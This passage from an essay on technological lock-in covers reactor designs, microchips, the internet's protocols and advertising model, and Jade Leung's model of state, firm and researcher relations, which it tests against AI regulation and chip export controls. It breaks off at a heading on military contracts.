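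The Soviet case is some evidence that light water had merits of its own. General Electric and Westinghouse could not sell reactors in the Soviet Union, yet Soviet engineers also developed pressurised-water reactors, and they kept building them after Chernobyl, when they stopped starting new graphite reactors. But the Soviets had also put pressurised-water reactors in submarines, so naval work may have influenced their choice too.

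The weak claim of path dependence is convincing here, because without the Navy, light-water reactors would have reached the civilian market later and with much less development behind them. The strong claim, that a better reactor lost, remains unproven. If it is true, it is probably an example of what Liebowitz and Margolis call second-degree path dependence, because nobody in 1955 could have known which design would turn out best.

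### Britain and Canada

Britain chose gas-cooled reactors because it wanted plutonium and had little enriched uranium to spare. Its Calder Hall station, which opened in 1956, made both plutonium and electricity. In 1965 the national electricity board compared an improved model, the advanced gas-cooled reactor, with an American boiling-water reactor and judged the British design cheaper. Dungeness B, the first advanced gas-cooled station ordered, did not supply electricity until 1983. Three groups of companies each built a different version, so Britain learned little from one that it could apply to the next. No other country bought an advanced gas-cooled reactor, and Britain's next reactor was a pressurised-water model.

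Canada had worked on heavy water during the Second World War. It had no enrichment plant, and its industry could not easily make the huge steel vessel that a light-water reactor needs. Canadian engineers therefore put the fuel in hundreds of small pressure tubes, which operators can refuel one at a time without stopping the reactor. Ontario's public utility ordered about 20 reactors of this basic design, and for years they were among the most productive in the world. But their tubes aged badly, and in 1997 the utility announced that it would shut seven of them for long repairs.

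Canada exported its reactor design to several countries, including India, which later built its own version. A rival to light-water reactors could evidently survive with a patient public buyer that stuck to one design. Britain also had a public buyer, but it spread its orders over too many designs.

Britain and Canada are now both building light-water reactors. World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Performance Report 2025* (2025) counts eight advanced gas-cooled reactors and one pressurised-water reactor in Britain, where the two large units under construction are pressurised-water reactors. In June 2026 work started on a 300-megawatt boiling-water reactor at Darlington in Ontario, according to World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database*.

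### Whether other designs can return

The lead of light-water reactors is still growing. The figures below come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body. They combine its *In Operation & Suspended Operation Reactors* with its *Under Construction Reactors* (December 2025).

| Type | Operating | Under construction |
|---|---|---|
| Pressurised-water | 308 | 55 |
| Boiling-water | 45 | 2 |
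| Heavy-water | 46 | 1 |
| Gas-cooled | 9 | 0 |
| Graphite-moderated, water-cooled | 7 | 0 |
| Fast breeder | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 417 | 62 |

Light-water reactors make up 85 per cent of operating reactors and 92 per cent of those under construction. By July 2026 the number under construction had risen to 77, 37 of them in China (the IAEA's *Under Construction* (2026) does not divide them by type). China is also the main place where experience with a different design might build up. It has run a pair of high-temperature gas-cooled reactors since 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA flags leading SMR projects*, and the World Nuclear Association gives November 2026 as the construction start for a larger one at Xuwei.

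In the United States, licensing has favoured light-water reactors because the rules developed alongside them. A company with another design had to meet requirements written for light-water reactors or ask for exemptions. In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved a voluntary alternative called Part 53. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that applicants can propose their own measures of risk and show that their design meets them. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that in July the commission proposed a wider rewrite of its rules, and its chairman said the agency did not want to "force fit new technologies" into old frameworks. The agency will need experienced reviewers to judge unfamiliar designs, and it has been losing them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*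 (2026).

Fuel may be a harder problem. Many of the new designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium, which contains between 5 and 20 per cent uranium-235, while ordinary light-water fuel usually contains less than 5. In January 2026 Stein, in *Why Billions for Uranium Enrichment Still Won’t Deliver Nuclear Fuel*, described an impasse much like the one between the motor maker and the mills in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory. Enrichment companies will not build plants without long-term orders from many reactors, and young reactor companies cannot promise to buy that much. Congress had set up a programme for the government to act as the first buyer, but the government had not done so.

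Private buyers have since begun to sign contracts for this fuel. The enrichment company Centrus, which calls its Ohio plant the only licensed producer in the western world, signed four supply contracts between August and November 2026, all with advance payments. Freedom Bunker's *Reactor Developers Line Up For Uranium Enrichment From Centrus* (2026), a reposted market commentary, says that money from Meta, which has paid the reactor company Oklo in advance for electricity, is helping to fund one of these contracts. It puts current output at about 900 kilograms a year and the first fuel loads for the customers Centrus lists at 22.5 tonnes in total. Centrus does not expect to start its next full set of centrifuges until 2029. The Darlington reactor avoids this shortage because it runs on ordinary light-water fuel, so growing demand for electricity, including from data centres, may well help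 light-water reactors first.

Lindberg cites later work by Cowan and Hultén on three ways out of lock-in: a crisis in the existing technology, new regulation and a niche market. He thinks a crisis of confidence in light-water reactors would more likely end nuclear power than lead to a different reactor design. The most promising niche is again military. In August 2026 the US Army awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build and run very small reactors at its bases, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* (2026). A rule completed in October lets companies use test data from such government programmes when they apply for a commercial licence.

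Antares, one of the five, says that in June its test reactor became the first privately developed American non-light-water reactor to sustain a chain reaction in more than four decades. The Vanguard USA's *Antares signs BWXT TRISO fuel deal for microreactors* (2026) notes that the reactor produced no electricity. The units Antares plans for Fort Bragg in North Carolina will each generate at most one megawatt, less than a thousandth of the output of a typical new Chinese light-water reactor. A design that suits an army base or a submarine could still be a poor choice for a national grid.

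## Computers and the internet: public money, private standards and advertising

The American government was also the first customer for the integrated circuit, or microchip, which holds many transistors on one small piece of semiconductor. The armed forces lost their influence over chips within about twenty years because civilian demand grew much larger than theirs, whereas the Navy's type of reactor still dominates nuclear power. The Defense Department paid for the early internet, which passed to private companies in the 1990s.

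### The state as first buyer of microchips

Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated an integrated circuit in 1958 without government funding. The Army, Navy and Air Force were each paying for a different approach to smaller electronics, and Kilby's device fitted none of them, as Slomovic (1988) recounts in *Anteing Up*. But Texas Instruments had military customers in mind. Mowery, in *Federal policy and the development of semiconductors, computer hardware, and computer software*, compares the prospect of large contracts to a prize.

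Private buyers were sceptical of integrated circuits. IBM, the largest of these buyers, decided against using them in its new 360 series of computers. In 1962 NASA chose them for the guidance computer of its Apollo spacecraft, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II missile. The Apollo computer used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*.

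The table combines Slomovic's figures for shipments with average prices from a 1971 study by the economist John Tilton.

| Year | Total shipments ($ million) | Government share | Average price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1964 | 41 | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1966 | 148 | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1968 | 312 | 37% | $2.33 |

Tilton estimated that production costs fell by 20 to 30 per cent each time the total number of devices ever made doubled. Dividing the value of each year's shipments by that year's average price gives about 80,000 chips in 1962 and a running total of roughly 240 million by the end of 1968. The total therefore doubled between eleven and twelve times, and the price fell by about 23 per cent per doubling, which fits Tilton's estimate. The government paid for the early production, when chips were expensive, and civilian buyers arrived once prices had fallen.

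Military demand also affected which material the industry used. Most early transistors were made of germanium, which worked poorly at high temperatures. The armed forces were willing to pay more for silicon, and silicon devices overtook germanium ones in 1966. Silicon also forms an insulating oxide layer that suits integrated circuits, so it would probably still have replaced germanium without military buyers, but later.

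As a buyer, the government also avoided relying on a single company. The armed forces required a "second source" for each chip, another American firm that could make an identical one, so suppliers had to share designs and manufacturing knowledge. An antitrust settlement in 1956 made AT&T, whose laboratory had invented the transistor, license its patents cheaply. Established electronics firms received most federal research money, but in 1959 newer firms made 63 per cent of semiconductor sales. Mowery contrasts this with western Europe, where defence ministries mostly bought from their usual suppliers.

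The government's share of semiconductor purchases fell from 48 per cent in 1960 to 12 per cent in 1977. Manufacturers became reluctant to make special chips for a small customer with demanding tests, and in 1979 the Defense Department started its own programme to catch up. Intel stayed out, partly because secrecy rules might have stopped it from selling the results elsewhere.

### ARPA's network

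The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) wanted researchers at different sites to share expensive computers. Telephone calls at the time held a line open from end to end, which wastes capacity when computers send data in bursts. ARPA paid for a network that used packet switching. The sending computer cuts a message into short blocks, each labelled with its destination, and machines along the way forward each block separately, so many users can share a line.

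The resulting network, ARPANET, began operating in 1969. Many telephone engineers doubted that packet switching would work. In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, Ruttan (2006) credits a public demonstration in October 1972 with changing minds, and argues that no other organisation was prepared to supply the money and expertise.

### Whether it took the military

The economist Vernon Ruttan argues that aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and the space industries would all have developed much later without military and defence-related spending. He counts research contracts as well as purchases, and includes spending by NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission. Ruttan had previously studied how public research supports industry, and he reluctantly wrote a book about the military's part in it after coming to believe he had overlooked it.

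His evidence is historical narrative, so the length of each delay is a matter of judgement. Some of his numbers are also doubtful. He puts the defence share of semiconductor sales in 1960 at almost 80 per cent, but the official figures that Slomovic reproduces put it at 48 per cent. Slomovic thinks it likely that telephone switching and larger computers would eventually have created the chip industry anyway, and that government brought it forward by a few years at best.

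Brauer (2007), in *Review article*, more harshly criticizes Ruttan's suggestion that the internet might have come at least a decade later without the military. He argues that scientists would have wanted to connect their computers anyway, and that Congress could have given the money to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency for university research. He adds that a dominant military buyer may have locked in designs that served civilians less well.

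European history supports part of Brauer's case. Donald Davies of Britain's National Physical Laboratory independently conceived packet switching in 1965 with civilian uses in mind, and Louis Pouzin built a network in France in the 1970s whose design influenced the internet's. But Davies could not get money for a national network, and Pouzin's government ended his funding. Packet switching did not need the military, but it did need years of large-scale funding before it could earn anything. All three projects relied on public money, so they support Ruttan's argument for long-term government funding more strongly than his argument for military funding.

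Steam and electricity show that new general-purpose technologies don't always need military money. Ding and Dafoe say commercial users started steam, and Ruttan himself says the private sector alone carried out the initial development of electric power. He notes that James Watt relied on a cannon-maker's boring machine to make accurate cylinders for his steam engines, but that contribution was much smaller than the Pentagon's role in chips. Ruttan's argument is convincing mainly for the United States in the decades after 1945, when the military had an unusually large budget and could wait for results.

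Ruttan (2008), in *General Purpose Technology, Revolutionary Technology, and Technological Maturity*, predicted that neither the military nor private companies, with their "impatient capital", were likely to be an important source of new general-purpose technologies in the next few decades. If AI is a general-purpose technology, he was probably wrong about the companies. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, cites a count in which industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024, although public money had supported AI research since the early 1960s.

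### TCP/IP against the official standard

By the mid-1970s, several packet networks existed but could not exchange data. Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn designed a pair of protocols, or sets of rules for communication, to connect them. The Internet Protocol (IP) carries packets from one network to the next, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) lets the computers at each end check that everything has arrived. TCP/IP is a gateway technology because it connects networks while letting each keep its own equipment. ARPA made every ARPANET site adopt it by 1 January 1983, after briefly turning off the old protocol in 1982 as a warning.

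From the late 1970s, the International Organization for Standardization worked on a rival to the internet protocols (TCP/IP) called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). European governments and telephone monopolies supported it, as did computer makers that wanted to weaken IBM's dominance of the market. The Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015) says governments in almost every other country opposed the internet protocols, which they saw as non-standard American technology. The American government supported both. ARPA and the NSF paid for TCP/IP networks, while the Commerce Department issued a rule in 1988 that would require federal agencies to buy OSI products.

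Russell (2013), in *The Internet That Wasn't*, attributes OSI's failure largely to its committee process. Anyone with a serious interest could take part, and the delegates had to reach consensus. Telephone companies wanted the network to set up a fixed path for each connection, which would keep them in control, while many computer scientists wanted packets to travel independently. The committees often settled such disputes by allowing both methods, so two products could follow the standard and still be unable to communicate. IBM's delegates had little reason to hurry a standard meant to weaken IBM. The general model took until 1984, and many of the detailed protocols took longer.

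TCP/IP had a much smaller group of designers and a single sponsor, ARPA, that could impose a deadline. ARPA also paid for a version that programmers at Berkeley included in their Unix operating system from 1983. Universities could get the software for little more than the cost of the tape, and anybody could read the internet's specifications for free, whereas the official standards bodies sold theirs. Engineers could therefore set up a network within a week.

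In the comment *OSI* (2013), Chiappa, an engineer who worked on the early internet, calls Russell's history accurate but says it gives too little weight to TCP/IP's head start, which network effects reinforced. By the time usable OSI products were on sale, most university networks were running TCP/IP. The American government stopped insisting on OSI in 1995.

The case resembles Arthur's model, with the large difference that the sequence of adoption was hardly random, because ARPA's money and orders produced much of the early lead. It is hard to say whether OSI would have been better, because nobody ran it at a comparable scale. Some parts of OSI survive in the internet, including the format of the certificates that secure websites use to prove their identity.

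### An upgrade that has taken thirty years

TCP/IP did have one clear weakness, its limited supply of addresses. In the late 1970s its designers gave each address 32 binary digits, enough for about 4.3 billion addresses, which was generous for an experiment. By the early 1990s engineers could see that these would run out. In 1992 the board that oversaw the internet's design proposed a replacement based on an OSI protocol with longer addresses, and many engineers revolted. Crocker (2013, *OSI*), who helped to manage the standards process at the time, thinks the OSI-based protocol had a reasonable chance in a fair comparison, and that people were angry mainly because the board had chosen before the comparison was finished.

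The engineers instead designed IP version 6 (IPv6), with 128-bit addresses, and published the first specification in 1995. A device that supports only the older version, IPv4, cannot communicate directly with one that supports only IPv6. A company that adopts IPv6 must therefore keep IPv4 running until nearly everyone else has switched. It pays for both and saves little, an example of the lock-in described earlier.

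This lock-in can be measured, unlike the keyboard's. According to Google, the share of its users who reach it over IPv6 was below 1 per cent in early 2012, passed 10 per cent around the start of 2016 and was just under half in late 2025. France, Germany and India were then above 70 per cent, while Spain was far behind. The price of an IPv4 address is another measure, because it shows what people will pay to stay compatible. Since 2024 Amazon's cloud service has charged half a cent an hour for each public IPv4 address, or about $44 a year, and nothing for an IPv6 one.

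The last unallocated blocks of IPv4 addresses went to the regional registries in 2011, but the internet kept growing. Home routers and mobile networks let many devices share one public address by rewriting the addresses on packets as they pass. Like the rotary converter, this gateway lets people keep the old system longer. The companies quickest to adopt IPv6 have often been those with few old addresses. India's Jio, for example, built a mobile network for hundreds of millions of customers from 2016 and used IPv6 from the start. Choosing short addresses was at most a second-degree error in Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, since nobody in the 1970s expected billions of phones.

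### From a research network to a commercial one

The NSF's backbone network, which connected American universities from 1986, was for research and education, and its rules barred most commercial traffic. Companies that wanted to sell access built their own networks and connected them to one another. Congress relaxed the rules in 1992. The NSF then helped set up exchange points where private networks could connect, gave regional networks shrinking subsidies to buy service from the private networks, and shut down its own backbone in April 1995.

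Kim argues that the foundations of the internet stayed public in an important sense, because companies still used protocols that publicly funded researchers had designed. That is true of how data moves, but companies supplied the ways to pay for a web page and to prove who was reading it, which those protocols did not include.

A change in the law made it much safer for online services to publish what their users wrote. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a defamatory message because it moderated its forums, while an earlier ruling had protected a service that did not. Services thus had a reason not to moderate at all. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars treating a service as the publisher of what its users post and protects it when it removes material in good faith. The exceptions include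 copyright and federal criminal law.

Without such a rule, a site with millions of daily posts would have had to check them before publication or risk constant lawsuits. The European Union adopted a weaker limit on liability in 2000 and produced no platform of comparable size, so legal protection alone can't explain the American companies' growth.

### Why advertising paid for it

Early websites could have charged readers, but card fees were too high for payments of a few cents, and several digital-money companies failed. Free services also grow faster, which matters most when people value a service because others use it. Banner advertisements appeared in 1994. That year Lou Montulli, a programmer at the browser company Netscape, invented the cookie, a small file that lets a website recognise a returning visitor, for example to keep track of a shopping basket.

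Advertising companies that placed advertisements on many sites could use cookies to track a reader from one site to the next. In 1997 the internet's standards body advised browser makers to block this by default, but the main ones did not. Apple's browser later began to block such cookies. Google, which owns the most popular browser and earns most of its money from advertising, announced in 2020 that it would do the same, but had abandoned the plan by 2025.

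In a 1998 paper, Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Two years later Google began selling advertisements next to its search results. From 2002 it ranked them by what the advertiser offered per click multiplied by how often people clicked. An advertisement offering 50 cents per click with a click rate of 3 per cent would earn $15 per thousand views, so it ranked above one offering $1 with a rate of 1 per cent, which would earn $10. This system rewarded relevant advertisements and made data about users' behaviour very valuable. In 2024 advertising brought in about three-quarters of the revenue of Google's parent company and about 98 per cent of the revenue of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

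### Ranking for attention

A social network's advertising revenue depends on how many people use it, how long they stay, how many advertisements they see per hour and what each one sells for. Showing more advertisements per hour drives people away, so the company has a strong reason to increase the time people spend on the network. In 2012 YouTube switched its recommendations from favouring videos that got more clicks to favouring those that people watched for longer.

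Facebook ranks the posts in a user's feed by predicting how the user will respond to each one. After a change in 2018, it gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction such as an angry face, and 30 for a substantial comment, according to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021. Suppose a holiday photograph has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 0.1 per cent chance of a comment. It scores 0.1 + 0.03, or 0.13. A political post with a 2 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a comment scores 0.02 + 0.3, or 0.32, and appears above the photograph.

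This could happen without anyone at Facebook wanting more arguments. The company presented the change as a way to encourage conversation between friends. Around the same time, it said it was accepting a loss of about 50 million hours of use a day from showing fewer viral videos, so it was not simply maximising the time people spent on Facebook. Its researchers later warned that publishers and political parties were adapting by posting angrier material.

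Experiments on ranking have given mixed results. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with a newest-first feed for about 800 users in 2023. The ranked feed contained more anger and hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. Andrew Guess and colleagues, who worked with Meta, studied about 23,000 Facebook and 21,000 Instagram users around the 2020 election. People who received newest-first feeds spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change after three months. Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation for part of that period, so the ordinary algorithm may have been more harmful than the one in the test.

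### Paying people to leave

Several experiments have paid people to stop using a platform. Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections. About 1,660 of them were willing to leave for four weeks for $102 or less, and the researchers paid a random subset of this group to do so. Those who left gained about an hour a day, and spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised views on political issues. After the payments ended, they still used Facebook over a fifth less than the comparison group.

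In a larger project in 2020, again with Meta's cooperation, researchers studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid some to leave the platform for the six weeks before the presidential election and compared them with others who left for only one week. Staying off for longer improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users. This time the researchers found little or no effect on polarisation. In a much smaller study in Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who left Facebook thought slightly worse of other ethnic groups, apparently because some had few offline contacts outside their own group.

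Leaving Facebook therefore has small benefits for the individual, at least among adults who volunteer and over a few weeks. The experiments provide much less evidence about the effects on society as a whole. Someone who leaves Facebook still has friends who use it, reads newspapers that write headlines for it and votes for politicians who campaign on it. If the platforms have changed politics through those routes, they have affected both the people who left and the comparison group, so comparing the two will not reveal the change.

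Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tried to measure how other people's use of TikTok and Instagram affects the apps' value to a user. They asked more than 1,000 American students to put a price on leaving each app for four weeks. On average, students wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if everyone else stayed. But they would pay an average of $28 to have everyone at their college, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. Many were apparently using the apps mainly because others did. This is a strong sign of lock-in, although few of the students had experienced what they were valuing.

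Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, so researchers could test its effect on whole communities. Luca Braghieri and colleagues found that students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after it arrived. Facebook had no news feed for nearly all of that period, so the harm they found must have come from something other than the ranking of posts, perhaps from students comparing themselves with one another.

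## Satellites, biotechnology and encryption: a model of states, firms and researchers, tested on AI

The American armed forces bought the first microchips and paid for the early internet, and private companies later took over both. In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), Jade Leung argues that governments, firms and researchers go through a similar sequence whenever a technology matters to both the economy and national security. She built a general model of the sequence and compared it with the American histories of aerospace, biotechnology and encryption. She then used it to predict the politics of AI, and those predictions can now be checked against events since 2019.

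### Leung's model

Leung studies what she calls strategic general-purpose technologies, which could be worth a great deal to the economy and substantially affect national security. Firms must be able to keep some of the economic value, or they would have no reason to invest. These technologies can matter to security because armed forces want them, or because they can do harm through misuse, accidents or slower changes such as a less stable balance between rival powers.

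The model has three actors. The state, meaning the national government, wants economic growth, military strength and protection from the technology's risks. Firms want profit. Researchers want to pursue and publish their research. Money for research, the ability to innovate, the law and public concern can each help or limit these actors. The same factor often helps one actor and limits another. For example, only the state can pass laws, and firms and researchers have to follow them.

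Leung divides a technology's life into three phases. In "emergence and promise", governments fund most of the research because the payoff is too uncertain for private investors. In "commercialisation and proliferation", firms turn the research into products, private money replaces public money and the technology spreads abroad. The armed forces start to want the firms' products, and security officials to worry about who else is buying them. In "consolidation and contestation", a few large firms dominate the market and clash with the state more often. A sudden event, such as a notorious accident or misuse, usually triggers this phase.

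Two actors cooperate when their aims fit and one has something the other lacks, as when a government with money funds academics with ideas. They conflict when their aims clash and at least one can obstruct the other. The model predicts that governments will increasingly depend on firms' technology and also try harder to stop firms and researchers from passing it to foreign rivals. Firms take over from governments as the main supporters of research. They also face growing criticism, from the public for selling to the military and from researchers over ethics.

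### Satellites and China

In the early 1990s, American satellite makers wanted to use cheap Chinese rockets. Officials feared that helping China launch satellites would also help it build missiles, because missiles use similar rockets. Congress had restricted such launches in 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square, but the president could grant exceptions.

The satellite companies were good at getting the rules relaxed. In August 1993 President Clinton imposed sanctions on China for passing missile technology to Pakistan, which stopped several large satellite contracts. After intense lobbying, he exempted the affected companies by January 1994 and lifted the sanctions by October. In December he put the chief executive of Hughes, a satellite maker, in charge of his Export Council. In 1996 he moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the State Department to the friendlier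 Commerce Department.

The decisive event came in February 1996, when a Chinese rocket carrying an American satellite exploded. Two American companies, Loral and Hughes, helped investigate the cause and shared their findings with the Chinese. When this became public in 1998, a congressional committee concluded that China's acquisitions of American technology had damaged national security. Congress returned licensing to the State Department and classed commercial satellites as munitions, whoever was buying them. Loral and Hughes paid fines of $20 million and $32 million, although the investigations had not conclusively proved the government's case.

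The stricter rules delayed even shipments of ordinary screws, and a Canadian operator switched to a French supplier to avoid the licensing. Leung reports that American firms' share of the world market for satellite components fell from 90 per cent in 1995 to 56 per cent in 1999. The rules can explain only part of that fall, since Congress did not pass them until late 1998. Suspicion of China kept the controls in place for about 15 years. A law signed in January 2013 let the president loosen them. Most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in 2014, but exports to China remained banned.

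### Biology after the anthrax letters

American biotechnology began with publicly funded university research. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* that an inventor could patent a genetically engineered bacterium. Private investment then quickly grew much larger than the government's. For about two decades the government mainly wanted the industry to grow. An international treaty already banned biological weapons, so the armed forces had less reason to be interested in biotechnology than in space.

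In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people. Within weeks Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which barred several groups from handling the most dangerous germs and toxins, including most citizens of countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. A 2002 law made laboratories register these materials and submit their staff to security checks. Leung also includes among the responses tighter visas and "deemed export" rules, under which teaching a controlled technique to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. The FBI later concluded that the sender was an American scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, so rules aimed at foreigners would not have stopped the attack.

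The government had less success controlling what scientists published. In 2004 it set up an advisory board on research that could help both medicine and terrorists. In 2011 the board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. After flu experts argued that other laboratories needed the details, the board reversed its advice, and both papers appeared in full in 2012. Meanwhile Project BioShield, a $5.6 billion fund, paid companies to develop drugs and vaccines against biological attack. As the model predicts, the state was restricting the field while relying on it more.

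### Encryption, from DES to the Clipper chip

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, did almost all American research on codes. Then banks needed to protect electronic payments, and academics such as Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford began publishing their own methods. The NSA wanted codes that protected Americans but that it could still break when they were used abroad.

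The government's Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977 grew out of an IBM design. An attacker can always try every possible key, so the key's length in bits (binary digits) limits a code's strength. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. According to the NSA's own history, IBM wanted 64 bits, the NSA wanted 48, and they settled on 56. In 1998 campaigners spent less than $250,000 on a machine that could try every 56-bit key in about nine days. The same machine would have needed more than six years for 64-bit keys, but under an hour for 48-bit keys. DES was otherwise well designed, and it resisted a method of attack that academics did not discover until around 1990.

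The agency also pressed researchers to submit papers for review before publication, and many did so voluntarily. By the 1980s it had largely given up on controlling research and focused on products. For much of the 1990s, companies could generally export software only with 40-bit keys, all of which the campaigners' machine could have tried in about 12 seconds.

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while two government agencies each kept half of the chip's key. Police with legal authority could combine the halves and listen. Companies doubted that foreigners would buy a product the American government could unlock, and privacy groups objected. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. Few people bought the device, and the government dropped the plan.

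By then strong encryption was spreading without the government's permission. Philip Zimmermann had released a free encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy, in 1991, and foreign companies were selling products that American companies could not export. The government relaxed most of its export limits in 2000. In 2001 it replaced DES with a much stronger standard, designed by two Belgians and chosen in an open competition.

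The NSA's early choice of a short key lasted about 24 years, mainly because banks and equipment makers had built DES into their systems. The agency's attempt to control strong encryption failed because anyone could copy software. Satellites were easier to control because few companies could build them and the government could stop a shipment by refusing a licence.

### How well the model fitted

The table gives Leung's own verdict on whether each relationship developed as the model predicts.

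| Prediction | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| State relies more on firms' technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State tries harder to stop firms spreading it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public criticises firms more for selling to the state | No | No | Yes |
| State support for research matters less | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State tries harder to stop researchers spreading knowledge | No | Yes | Yes |
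| Firms' support for research matters more | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers clash more with firms over ethics | No | Yes | No |

That makes 16 successful predictions out of 21. Nine of the 16 concern firms replacing the state as the source of money and new technology, as one would expect of any invention that sells well. Leung marks the other five "not relevant" rather than wrong, which is generous, because if the model predicts growing criticism of aerospace firms and hardly anybody criticises them, the prediction has failed.

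Most of the model's failures involve public concern, and Leung accepts that her evidence on this is inconclusive. She suggests that the model is missing three factors, including whether a technology had military or civilian origins and whether the state is its main customer. The state tried to control satellites and encryption, which had military origins, from the start, but worried about civilian biotechnology only later. Aerospace firms, including newer ones such as SpaceX, had little power to resist the state because they depended on government contracts.

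The remaining factor is that some firms attract more criticism than others. Apple publicly fought the FBI in 2016 over access to a locked iPhone because its customers cared about privacy. Less visible telecommunications companies gave the NSA data and attracted far less attention.

These factors are plausible, but Leung has added three explanations to account for three cases. She also says the cases helped her refine the model, so they cannot test it independently. She chose only American cases because the United States led these industries for much of the twentieth century. A country that has to import a technology would presumably behave differently, since it has little to withhold. AI is therefore the first independent test of the model, and only for events after July 2019, when she finished writing.

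### Stricter law

In 2019 Leung predicted that the largest AI companies would face more legal limits, mainly because of the American government's concern for national security. Many commentators at the time thought these companies were too big to regulate.

The European Union passed the most comprehensive law, the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets duties for the makers of general-purpose models. The strictest duties, for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

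In the United States, individual states acted first, and they did so without a preceding disaster on the scale of the anthrax letters. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, has similar aims and takes effect in January 2027.

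The federal government mostly went the other way. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about their largest training runs, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the order. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. On 29 September 2026 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

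Kim thinks the state has less control over AI than it had over the internet, because private firms built the underlying models and governments cannot see where development is heading. She proposes following the example of genetically modified crops in the 1990s, when governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply and who had to show that they were safe, without trying to match the biotechnology companies' research. California's law requires much less, since a developer can release a model without first convincing a regulator that it is safe.

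Leung was right that the law would become stricter, but wrong about who would tighten it and why. State legislators and the EU, neither of which is in her model, did so mostly out of concern for public safety and individual rights. This prediction therefore gets half a mark. It would fail for the United States if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them with something comparable.

### Export controls on chips

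Leung's most specific prediction was that the United States would use export controls to keep AI from its rivals. She expected companies and scientists to object, and thought controls on software would work poorly, as they had with encryption. The Commerce Department had already asked for comments, in November 2018, on controlling a long list of AI technologies.

In October 2022 the department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. One test multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processed. Chips that scored 4,800 or more were restricted if they could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100, which performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, scored 4,992. Nvidia then made a version for China, the A800, that calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only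 400 gigabytes per second. A year later the department dropped the data-speed condition, so the A800 was restricted too.

Nvidia next offered China the H20, which scored about 2,400. The Trump administration blocked it in April 2025 but allowed it in July, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. In December Trump said he would allow exports of the H200 in return for 25 per cent. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the original limit and nearly seven times the H20's score. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications for such chips case by case, where before it had expected to refuse them.

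The administration also scrapped a Biden rule on exporting the most advanced models before companies had to comply with it. The controls that lasted were on hardware, which supports Leung's view that software is harder to control. But she had rated microprocessors "low" for security relevance when choosing her cases, and they became the main technology the government tried to keep from China.

This was her best prediction. Even the loosening resembles the satellite case, in which Hughes won concessions much as Nvidia did. But if both tightening and loosening fit the model, it can predict a struggle over exports but not who will win. The clearest evidence against it would be a lasting end to the controls while the United States and China remained rivals.

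### Military contracts

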